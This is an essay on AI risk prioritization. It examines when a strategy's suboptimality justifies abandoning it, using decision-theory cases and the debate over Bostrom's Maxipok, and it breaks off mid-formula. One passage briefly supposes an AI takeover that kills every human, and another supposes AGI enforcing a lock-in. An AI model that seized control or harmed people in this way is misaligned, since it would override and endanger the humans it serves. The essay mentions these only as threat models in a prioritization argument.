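# When showing that a strategy is suboptimal justifies abandoning it in AI risk prioritization

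## What it means to call a strategy suboptimal

AI risk prioritization means deciding which dangers from artificial intelligence to address, and how, when there isn't enough money, staff and time to address them all. People doing this often rely on simple strategies, and critics often argue that because a strategy is suboptimal, its users should abandon it. One recently criticized strategy is Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential). MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that it can lead to "suboptimal or even harmful decisions". Whether suboptimality is a reason to abandon a strategy depends on what "suboptimal" means, and people use the word for at least three different faults.

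In AI risk, funders choose which projects to pay for, researchers choose which problems to work on, developers decide how much to spend on safety and when to release a model, and governments decide what to regulate. None of them can examine every option. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field, and it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Staff time was the main limit on its work. It had shortened its grant investigations and expected to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones.

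Funders and governments fill the gap with rules. One rule is a bar, the minimum return expected of a grant. Coefficient Giving staff (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explained that a group may perform well and still go unfunded because its next project falls below the bar, or because nobody has time to recheck its finances every few months. Another rule ranks causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability: how much harm a problem does, how little others spend on it, and how readily more money would reduce it. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used this rule in its global health work. Governments have a further reason to use rules, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the "evidence dilemma": policymakers cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on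 too little also has risks (One Giant Leap, *The AI evidence dilemma*). AI progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page on the same report (2026), and regulators have to act before knowing which will happen.

### Expected value

The usual yardstick for choices of this kind is expected value: the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an option A,

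EV(A) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o if the chooser takes A) × V(o),

where P is a probability and V a number for how good the outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* works through the case of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry and unencumbered is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected value of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Now keep the same order of preference but change the numbers to 4, 2 and 8. Taking the umbrella comes to 4, leaving it comes to 4.4, and the better choice flips. A critic who shows only that a rival strategy could end in a better outcome has therefore left the expected values open. They depend on how much better the outcome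 is, and how likely.

Expected value has its own critics. *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), a companion entry in the encyclopedia, calls maximizing expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four problems for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Some of these matter a lot when the stakes include human extinction. Expected value is still the natural place to start, since most people in this debate argue in its terms.

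### Three charges

A critic who calls a strategy suboptimal may mean that it is *not objectively best*, because some other option would turn out better given all the facts, including those nobody knows. The critic may also mean that it is *not best on the evidence*, because some other option has a higher expected value when the chooser's evidence is weighed without error. Or the critic may mean that it is *a worse rule for its actual users* than some other rule they could follow with the time, knowledge and habits they have.

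An example from medical ethics shows how they differ. *Moral Decision Guides* (Smith, 2022) describes a case that originated with the philosopher Frank Jackson. Dr. Jill has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She knows that Drug B would partially cure him, and that one of Drugs A and C would completely cure him while the other would kill him. On her evidence, A and C are equally likely to be the cure.

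| Treatment | Value if A is the cure (probability 0.5) | Value if C is the cure (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drug B is not objectively best. If A is the cure, A beats it by 10, and if C is the cure, C does. Jill can be certain of this before she writes the prescription. Yet Drug B is best on the evidence, by a wide margin. It also comes out well as a rule. Suppose that Jill meets a hundred such patients, each with a fresh pair of unlabelled drugs. Giving the drug whose effect she knows yields 4,000 units of value. Picking one of the strong drugs yields about fifty cures and fifty deaths, or −2,500. A rule of always giving the complete cure would yield 5,000, but Jill has no way of following it. (The Miners case, a puzzle about saving trapped miners from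 a flood, has the same structure.)

Nearly every strategy falls short of the objectively best one, so that fault alone is no reason to prefer one strategy to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by the philosopher Eric Wiland, who pointed out that if people ought always to do what will in fact have the best consequences, then even the morally best people act wrongly most of the time.

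The charge that a strategy is not the best option given the evidence is more serious, and harder to prove. The critic has to compare expected values, which requires at least rough estimates of how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely it is. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, The Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, thinks most people can't do this in most real decisions, because they would have to list the possible outcomes of each act, assign each a value and a probability, and calculate the result. He therefore doubts that moving from actual to expected results makes a moral theory any more practical. Critics face the same difficulty when they claim that a funder's strategy falls short in expected value, because the claim depends on a calculation that the funder could not finish.

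Calling a strategy a worse rule for its users judges it as a decision procedure, a method for choosing, and this charge can be false even when the previous one is true. Suppose a grantmaker has 100 hours, more money than she can place in that time, and all the files she needs. Weighing the files without error takes her 20 hours per grant and leads to grants worth 10 units each. Using a checklist takes 5 hours per grant and leads to grants worth 6 units on average. The checklist often misses the choice her evidence supports, but over the 100 hours it yields twenty grants worth 120 units in total, while the careful method yields five worth 50. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* relied on the same distinction in suggesting that the heuristic may have a good amount of value even if the strong claim behind it is false.

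### Domination

Two options can be ranked without settling the probabilities when one *dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. In Jill's table, Drug B dominates no treatment because it scores 40 in both columns and no treatment scores 0. As long as the choice does not affect which state obtains, the difference in expected value between options X and Y is the sum over states of P(s) × [V(X, s) − V(Y, s)]. If X dominates Y, none of these terms is negative, so no assignment of probabilities can give Y the higher expected value.

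In extreme cases, the two options can have the same expected value. The philosopher Brian Skyrms imagined a bet on a dart whose point has no width. The bettor loses $100 if the dart hits the exact centre of the board, and otherwise nothing happens. The chance of hitting the exact centre is zero, so accepting and refusing tie, but nobody sensible accepts. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposes using domination to break such ties.

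A dominating option is the clearest case for switching, provided that the chooser has identified it, it is available, and the chooser loses nothing by switching. A chooser who hasn't identified the option has nothing to switch to. An option must also be more than physically possible to count as available. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder observed that some sequence of moves would beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, and an ordinary player could make each of those moves, but the player does not know how to beat Karpov. Finally, losses from switching can remove the dominance. If a new strategy is better by 5 in some states and equal in the rest, but switching itself loses 3, then the new strategy is worse in the rest, and the chooser has to weigh the probabilities of the states.

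A dominance argument requires that the choice not affect which state occurs. For example, a developer might be richer if it spent nothing on security, whether or not thieves steal its model, but this comparison ignores the fact that spending on security lowers the chance of theft. Decision theorists still disagree about cases in which a choice is evidence about the state without causing it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected the player to refuse the open one. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, yet players who take only the closed box are far more likely to find the million.

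Domination is rare among the AI risk strategies that people seriously dispute. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while its other teams hedge across several possible dates. Plans for an early arrival do better than slower programmes if AI comes early and worse if it comes late, so neither dominates. A critic of either has to argue about how likely early and late arrival are.

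### Two kinds of ignorance

People miss the best option either because they lack a fact or because they haven't put together the facts they have. Jill lacks a fact. Thinking wouldn't tell her which drug kills, and only new evidence, such as a laboratory test, would help her. A weak chess player who walks into a checkmate two moves away knows the position and how every piece moves, but hasn't put that information together. A friend could explain the trap one move at a time without telling the player anything new. This example comes from Wolfgang Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* (2026), which describes the problem as "one of access, not ignorance".

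Standard decision theory assumes that choosers have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, so it cannot represent someone who fails to do so. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) drops this assumption. It models boundedly rational agents, who have limited time, information and computing power, as people who do not know all the logical and mathematical implications of their own knowledge. Derek Parfit's work in ethics also allows for such agents, because it distinguishes acts that are wrong relative to the facts, to the evidence and to the agent's beliefs, as The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* explains. For example, a funder that misreads its own data may act rightly relative to its beliefs but wrongly relative to its evidence.

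This difference matters for whether to abandon a suboptimal strategy because it affects whether a critic can say what to do instead. A critic who finds a mistake in someone's reasoning can often point to the faulty step, and correcting it then leads to a specific option that the chooser can adopt now. But when the chooser lacks a fact, the critic usually lacks it too. Jill's colleague may prove to her that there is a better drug than B on the shelf, but she still won't know which bottle to open.

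### What a successful charge can lead to

If a critic shows that one of the charges is correct, abandoning the strategy is only one possible response. Its users can also amend it, restrict it to some cases, keep it while they search for something better, or simply keep it.

Dropping a strategy always means switching to an alternative, even if that alternative is doing nothing. If Jill gives up Drug B without choosing a replacement, her patient gets the outcome in the bottom row of the table, which is 40 units worse. By contrast, when Coefficient Giving's AI staff closed one of their open calls for proposals, they had a specific plan for the staff time, which was to work out which organisations the field lacked and recruit people to found them. They added that they would rather have had the capacity to do both.

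Amending a strategy makes sense when its users can locate the fault. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the importance, neglectedness and tractability framework describes evaluators who in effect count one observation three times. When few people work on a problem, it scores well on neglectedness. It also scores well on importance and tractability, because the lack of work has left the problem serious and the easiest remedies untried. Evaluators can fix this by defining the criteria so that they no longer overlap, without abandoning the framework. MacAskill and Assadi also propose an amendment of sorts. They hold that reducing existential risk remains important and ask altruists to also prioritize other ways of improving the long-term future.

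Restricting a strategy makes sense when it fails only in cases that its users can recognize beforehand. Jill might give Drug B only to patients who need treatment today and send everyone else for a test.

The test also shows when to keep a strategy while searching for a better one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that gathering free evidence before acting is always rational, because the best option afterwards has an expected value at least as high as the best option before. With a perfectly reliable test, Jill could give the complete cure in either state, which would raise her expected value from 40 to 50. She should wait for the result if waiting reduces expected value by less than 10 units, and prescribe Drug B at once if it reduces it by more.

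Sometimes it is right to keep a suboptimal strategy. If no test can show which drug is best, Jill can agree that another available drug would work better for this patient and still prescribe Drug B to this patient and the next.

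## The dispute over Maxipok

Maxipok rests on an argument about how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each lives about a hundred years, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live here. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. That is his most cautious estimate. If future minds run mainly on computers and spread through space, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

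Bostrom inferred that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind, and he offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb for such choices. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that utilitarians should care more about the safety of technological development than about its pace, because a catastrophe would lose all future lives and a year's delay only a year's worth. If the future lasts a billion years at a steady population, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten million years.

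"At best, maxipok is a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion," Bostrom wrote, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. He meant it to help people with limited altruism set priorities. Maxipok also differs from choosing the action with the best worst case. Because extinction is always possible, that approach would favor whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is near, such as enjoying the time left.

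Bostrom counted three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction: humanity stagnates forever, develops its technology fully but in a dismally flawed way, or does well at first and then ruins its prospects. A permanent global tyranny could therefore qualify. The dispute is about permanent losses too small to count as drastic.

### An earlier exchange

Nick Beckstead raised the problem in the same year in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013). He agreed that what matters most is how people's actions affect the far future. But the size of the future multiplies the value of any lasting change to it, and preventing a catastrophe is only one such change. He called these lasting changes "trajectory changes". The United States Constitution is an example, since the men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and it is now hard to alter.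 A catastrophe is a bigger problem than a badly written constitution, but that alone doesn't make it the better problem to work on. Defenders of Maxipok would also have to compare how much work each problem already gets and how much difference more work would make.

In an emailed reply that Beckstead printed, Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best", which is safe and sterile. He thought the concept of existential risk was useful to the extent that likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad. If they vary continuously, people have to "resort to a more complicated calculation". He said that extinction fits the two-group picture, and that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible course over time. But he allowed that global values and coordination might vary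 more or less continuously, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them in the same way. Bostrom had therefore already described the circumstances in which Maxipok would be a poorer guide, and MacAskill and Assadi argue that we are in them.

### Splitting an action's impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a baseline in which the chooser simply wastes the time or money. They divide the action's impact into two parts:

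ΔEVx = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- x is the action and b is the baseline.
- ΔEVx is the action's overall impact, meaning how much it raises expected value above the baseline.
- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the chooser takes x, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if the chooser takes x and no existential catastrophe happens, and Kb is the same under the baseline.

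They call (Px − Pb)Kb the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making survival in good condition more likely. They call Px(Kx − Kb) its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe has value zero, the action's expected value is PxKx and the baseline's is PbKb. Subtracting the baseline's value from the action's, then adding and subtracting PxKb, gives the two parts.

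Some catastrophes could be far worse than extinction, and an action might make them less bad without making them less likely. The formula omits this third kind of impact because it assigns every catastrophe a value of zero.

MacAskill and Assadi call their main example Strong World Government. In it, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction from bioterrorism this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making future civilization 5% less valuable at all times. If we set Kb to 1 and ignore all other risks, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95.

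| Part of the impact | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Overall impact | 0.01 − 0.05 | −0.04 |

Anyone following Maxipok would form the government, and this would lower the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

The result depends on the numbers, because removing a risk while losing a fixed share of later value is worthwhile only when the risk is larger than the share. If the chance of extinction were 10%, the same government would have an overall impact of +0.05. MacAskill and Assadi supply both figures in their example, but real governments would have to estimate how much value a more authoritarian civilization loses over millions of years, and they have no track record to use.

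It also matters how the 5% loss comes about. Suppose the world government has a 5% chance of destroying all later value and otherwise does no harm. The expected loss is the same, but forming the government now removes a 1% risk of one existential catastrophe and creates a 5% risk of another. Anyone following Maxipok would refuse to form it. Maxipok gives the wrong answer in the original case because the loss is certain but too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

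### The precise version of Maxipok

To test Maxipok, *Beyond Existential Risk* restates it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. For example, "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" could mean 88%.

On these figures, a single action can refute this claim if it achieves at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact but less than 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. But refuting the claim does not by itself show that people lose by following the rule, as two hypothetical choices illustrate.

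| Choice | Project | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder picks A or B | A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| | B | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Another funder picks C or D | C | 100 | −60 | 40 |
| | D | 98 | 0 | 98 |

Project B is a counterexample to the precise version of Maxipok, since it is as good as any project overall but has only a fifth of the greatest existential impact. A funder who follows the rule nevertheless picks A and loses no overall value. In the choice between C and D, the precise version is true, because D, the only near-best project overall, is also near-best on existential impact, with a score of 98. But a funder who follows the rule picks C and loses 58 in overall value.

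The paper's thesis is that many interventions "rival" existential risk reduction in expected value. If so, the precise version of Maxipok is false, and a funder who works on something else may be doing equally well. But to show that Maxipok's followers should change what they fund, a critic needs projects that are better than the ones they already fund, or cases like C, in which the safest project does serious damage.

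### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi think the best defence of Maxipok is an assumption they call Dichotomy, a more precise version of Bostrom's remark to Beckstead. Dichotomy concerns how much difference intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. It holds that, whatever anyone does, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of possible futures, one where this difference is near zero and one where it has some high positive value.

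Maxipok follows given two further assumptions, both of which the paper accepts. The first is that people can meaningfully change the probability of the low cluster. The second is that moving the future within a cluster matters very little compared with moving it from one cluster to the other. Under these assumptions, trajectory impact is always small, and an action that is near-best overall must owe almost all of its value to its existential impact.

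#### Would good civilizations converge?

Futures would form two clusters if every reasonably good civilization went on to become nearly ideal. A civilization that achieves 1% of the possible value would then be good enough to achieve 90% eventually. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in an object that comes close enough instead of leaving it suspended halfway.

They doubt it because of cases like an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If learning it would be motivating, the dictator could choose never to learn it, to keep the same goals. How such a society turns out would depend mostly on what the dictator wants, which could be almost anything.

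An economic argument supports the other side. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral goals. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each unit of y adds about the same. Someone who already owns a thousand star systems gains little from spending another on personal comfort, so even a weak wish to do good would determine what happens to the rest. As people become enormously rich, they would spend almost everything on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes do not fade in this way, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. People's moral goals may also be mistaken. A civilization could spend its wealth on endless temples to a favoured god. The economic argument therefore makes it more likely that ideals will shape the future, but it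 is not a reason to expect those ideals to be good.

#### Is a near-best future easy to reach?

Another defence is that value has an upper limit. On this view, the value of a future always rises with total wellbeing (the sum of every individual's wellbeing) but never passes a ceiling, as with the function tanh. Since tanh(3) is about 0.995 and tanh(6) is about 0.99999, doubling total wellbeing from 3 to 6 adds almost no value. If the ceiling is low, most futures in which humanity survives will end up close to it.

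Many people's intuitions fit this picture. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future with a hundred billion happy, free people alive at any time, little suffering and an unspoilt Earth. They share the common-sense intuition that nobody should give up a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

However, the ceiling has to be in a narrow range. It must be low enough for most futures to approach it, but high enough that the present world hasn't already reached it, since otherwise protecting the future would gain little. If value has a ceiling, the best action for humans today also depends on who else exists. It would change if the universe already contained a huge number of alien civilizations, which seems absurd.

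Suffering is the biggest difficulty for this defence of Maxipok. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so value appears to have no matching lower limit. Futures could then lie anywhere along a long negative range, and making a terrible future less terrible might be the best thing to do. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If one happy solar system is near the upper limit of value, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of such a universe would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so this defence could recommend extinction.

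#### Are the best uses of resources vastly better?

Even without convergence or a ceiling, futures would cluster if the best way of using matter and energy produced far more value than nearly any other. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever yields the most value per unit of resources "valorium". A civilization that didn't produce valorium would have a future worth close to nothing compared with the enormously good future of one that did.

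Their precise version of the hypothesis excludes harmful uses of resources, along with the very best uses, and averages the efficiency of the rest. The hypothesis is true if that average is less than a thousandth of the average for uses within 10% of the most efficient use.

The hypothesis does not follow from the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, because we can infer little from that about which arrangements people are likely to make. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, for example, but General Motors produces cars all the time.

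Evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some indication that pleasure does too. All of this is weak evidence about beings designed for wellbeing in the far future, and MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about this defence, leaving it more open than the other two.

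### Two objections to Dichotomy

Even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, different groups may divide the universe among themselves. If groups producing valorium control 30% of it, the future has about 30% of the possible value, but their share could as easily be 10% or 70%. People today might be able to raise that share slightly by strengthening better moral views before space settlement begins. That would be a trajectory change, but too small to count as preventing a catastrophe.

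A reader of the forum version pointed out that if a vast number of groups split the universe, their differences will tend to average out. Most futures would then have similar value, the average would be hard to shift, and avoiding extinction before the split would matter most. The objection to Dichotomy is therefore strongest when a few large groups divide the universe.

Uncertainty creates a more general problem. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a two-cluster picture and 50% confident that futures are spread evenly between 0 and 100. They should then give a 25% probability to futures worth between 25 and 75, so the combined distribution no longer has two separate clusters. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick, because if the best futures are worth a thousand times more on the two-cluster view, that view will dominate the expected value even when it is unlikely.

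Assessing the reply requires comparing amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do this. On all five methods that the paper considers, a ceiling on value never makes the best futures better than they would be without one. On two of them, the hypothesis about valorium does make the best futures better. But anyone who relies on those two methods should also consider a theory on which valorium is a hundred thousand times better than ordinary uses of resources, and another on which it is ten billion times better. Each theory is less likely than the last, but not by enough to offset the higher stakes. The expected value then grows without limit, which MacAskill and Assadi take as a sign that something is wrong with the methods. Their objection weakens Dichotomy considerably, though it relies on controversial judgements about tiny probabilities.

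### Do smaller changes last?

A separate defence of Maxipok does not rely on Dichotomy. Perhaps the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe, including empires, wars and changes in values, fade over a million years. Existential risk would then be the only thing that people can permanently affect.

MacAskill and Assadi first object that this defends the wrong rule. If even global dictatorships fade, the aim should be to maximize the chance that civilization originating with humans survives in some form. An AI takeover that killed every human would still leave such a civilization, run by machines. The revised rule would therefore not support work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which many supporters of Maxipok regard as the most important work there is.

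They also think that smaller changes can last. They expect lock-in to be at least as likely this century as extinction. Lock-in is an event after which values, institutions or a distribution of power are very unlikely ever to change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can do intellectually, could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups and check themselves against earlier versions. Space settlement could also lead to lock-in. If the distances between star systems make them easy to defend, whoever settles one first could hold it permanently. Earlier events could have lasting effects if their consequences persist until lock-in. For example, a dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive during that time.

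These mechanisms are plausible, but no one has observed either. They show that smaller changes could last, but not that any particular reform made today would survive until a lock-in.

### Cotton-Barratt's objection

The fullest reply came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, in remarks collected on the Effective Altruism Forum as *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He was uncomfortable with the phrase "if Maxipok is false" because Maxipok is a heuristic, a simple method that people expect to fail sometimes, and a heuristic cannot be true or false. In his view, people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics they might reasonably have adopted.

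A claim *about* the heuristic can be false, and Cotton-Barratt thought the paper's real target was the claim that nearly everyone trying to do the most good impartially should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. He called this claim strong Maxipok. He doesn't accept it either, and had argued against it before while roughly accepting Dichotomy. He worried that people would mistake a refutation of strong Maxipok for a refutation of the heuristic.

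He also thought the precise version was stronger than what supporters had believed. Even when he would have described himself as broadly convinced by Maxipok, he was not sure he would have accepted the precise version, and he doubted Bostrom would have either. He credited the research paper with openly replacing the original claim with a precise one, and objected more to the forum summary.

The complaint is partly right, because some people did hold a strong view. Beckstead reported in 2013 that many people in the effective altruism community thought the best charities to fund must be ones focused on existential risk, and he quoted Luke Muehlhauser's view that on reflection many people would see reducing that risk as "the most valuable thing they can do". But even Muehlhauser's view could be true if the precise version were false. A single project that barely affected existential risk but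 came within 5% of the value of reducing it would refute the precise version, even if reducing the risk were still the most valuable thing to do.

For Cotton-Barratt, a proof that a better option exists would not be enough to justify giving up Maxipok as a heuristic. The precise version of Maxipok is a claim about which actions exist, so such a proof can refute it without identifying the better option. Before abandoning the heuristic, he also wanted "practical guidelines for finding better things". He thought it was great that MacAskill and Assadi offer some suggestions, but he thought they do not argue that *trying* to pursue those suggestions would do better in expectation than trying to follow Maxipok, or say in which cases it would. He therefore saw a bait-and-switch in which they refute a strong claim and then recommend projects that the refutation does not support.

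He may be asking too much in demanding guidelines. A funder that learns of a project better than its current ones can switch to it without a general method for finding others. But the funder does need a reason to think the project is better, and his objection holds on that point.

He also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the things people could lock in that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would be without any lock-in. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes, which people following Maxipok would already try to prevent. He allowed for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that uses its share well and one that does not. But the weaker claim might be enough to guide much of what people do.

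Cotton-Barratt gave his reasons in an earlier post, *Beyond Maxipok*. He argued that a civilization must get many decisions right to come anywhere near the best possible future, and is extremely unlikely to do so by chance. Great futures therefore mostly require a process that makes good decisions systematically, and such a process would probably get nearly everything right. He also explained why people would use Maxipok. Hardly anyone can predict an action's effects a thousand years ahead, but extinction is a rare exception because it is permanent. He was "fairly sceptical" of most other attempts to fix something for the long term, since they might prevent later people from reconsidering. Even so, he wanted to add a second aim to Maxipok, helping the world towards a good process for deciding its future.

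The weaker Dichotomy survives much of the paper's criticism. An immortal dictator with ordinary selfish goals is a counterexample to the idea that all surviving civilizations converge, but if that dictator's future is worth only 2% of the best one, it is also a catastrophe that Maxipok covers. Maxipok does not cover Strong World Government, where the loss is only 5%. To undermine the weaker claim, MacAskill and Assadi would have to show that such moderate permanent losses are common or unusually easy to prevent. The forum lists two replies to Cotton-Barratt's first comment, both his own, and neither MacAskill nor Assadi appears to have answered him.

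### What the argument establishes

Like nearly every strategy, Maxipok falls short of what would be objectively best. MacAskill and Assadi make the more serious charge that it is not the best strategy given the evidence, and they establish part of this. Their Strong World Government example proves that lowering existential risk can also lower expected value, and their argument against Dichotomy removes the main reason to assume that such conflicts must be negligible. But they do not estimate Px and Kx for any project that someone could fund today, so they have not shown that any particular choice guided by Maxipok is worse than an available alternative. Their summary, *Against Maxipok*, is suitably cautious in saying that other interventions "could be" at least as important as preventing catastrophes.

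The paper's arguments do not establish that Maxipok is a worse rule for the people who actually use it. Establishing that would require comparing people who follow Maxipok with people who follow something else, including the mistakes both groups would make. The paper proposes replacing Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", but it does not compare how well people would apply the two.

*Beyond Existential Risk* is more than an existence proof, because it names candidate interventions. It suggests delaying AGI through international agreements or limits on computing power, writing expiry dates into treaties on space and on the rights of digital beings so that governments must renew them, and temporarily banning claims on resources beyond Earth. It also suggests spreading power among the institutions that govern AGI and encouraging moral debate before anything becomes permanent. A funder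 could look for grants in any of these areas now. The paper notes that some of these interventions might also reduce existential risk, in which case a follower of Maxipok could support them too.

For the rest, a funder would have to estimate the terms in the formula. Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. Suppose the risk is 15%, so that Pb is 0.85, and Kb is 1. A grant that cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would have an existential impact of 0.00001. Suppose another grant would promote expiry dates in a space treaty and leave existential risk unchanged. If it has a 1% chance of getting the clause adopted, the clause has a 5% chance of averting a bad lock-in, and that lock-in would have reduced the future's value by 2%, then the grant raises K by the product of the three, 0.00001. Multiplying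 by 0.85 gives a trajectory impact of 0.0000085, slightly less than the first grant's impact. Doubling any one of the three guesses would raise it to 0.000017, well above the first grant's.

Nobody knows whether star systems are really easy to defend, or whether treaties signed now will still matter by the time anyone can reach other stars. But critics and funders could do more reasoning with the evidence they already have. For example, nobody has broken each proposal into steps, estimated each step from the history of treaties and constitutions, and compared the result with an existing grant. Beckstead was pessimistic about how much anyone can forecast this way, since nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of the life of Jesus. He took this as a reason to prefer broad measures, such as better education and political institutions, which do not depend on a specific forecast.

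Followers of Maxipok also have to make hard estimates. One reader of *Against Maxipok* complained that the rule assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. Some think the way to reduce the risk from AI is to slow its development, while others think it is to press on and solve alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous. Both groups can say they are following Maxipok, but if one of them is wrong, it is increasing the risk.

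## Knowing that a better option exists without knowing which

Cotton-Barratt would not abandon Maxipok just because someone proved that a better strategy exists. Philosophers study this kind of position with a puzzle about a rescuer who knows that one of her options is better than the safe one, but not which. She is physically able to carry out the better option, but she should still choose the safe one.

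### The Miners case

The Miners case goes back to the philosophers Donald Regan, who published a version in 1980, and Derek Parfit. In *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, Muñoz and Spencer suppose that floodwater threatens 100 miners, all of them in Shaft A and none in Shaft B. If the rescuer blocks the miners' shaft, all 100 live, and if she blocks the other, all 100 drown. If she blocks neither, the water divides and 10 die. She knows all this except which shaft the miners are in, and her evidence makes the two equally likely.

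| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Block B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Block neither | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd quote Parfit's version of this calculation, in which a one-in-two chance of saving 100 people counts as saving 50 and so is worse than saving 90 for certain. They add that "few disagree."

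So the rescuer should block neither shaft, even though she knows that this choice is not objectively best. Wherever the miners are, blocking one of the shafts would have saved ten more. Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case works the same way, since Dr. Jill knows that one of the two strong drugs is better than the one she prescribes.

Some philosophers find a paradox here. If the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A, and if they are in B, she ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so there is a shaft she ought to block, yet she ought to block neither. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane avoid the paradox by rejecting modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from P together with "if P, then Q". Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, thinks this is unnecessary because he accepts the two "if" sentences only as claims about which outcome would be best, and it may be wrong to gamble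 on getting the best outcome.

Andrić tests this by asking how the choice looks in hindsight. Oedipus killed a man, later learned that the man was his father, and concluded that he had acted wrongly. A rescuer who blocks neither shaft and then learns that the miners were in A has no such reason to conclude that she acted wrongly. Andrić thinks that if she had blocked A and saved everyone, bystanders should blame her for the risk she took. By the same reasoning, showing afterwards that another grant would have done more good does not by itself show that the funder chose badly.

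### The reliability threshold

The rescuer should try for the better option if she is good enough at finding it. Let S be the value of the safe option, B the value of a correct pick and L the value of a wrong pick, where B is greater than S and S is greater than L. If she picks correctly with probability q, trying has an expected value of

qB + (1 − q)L.

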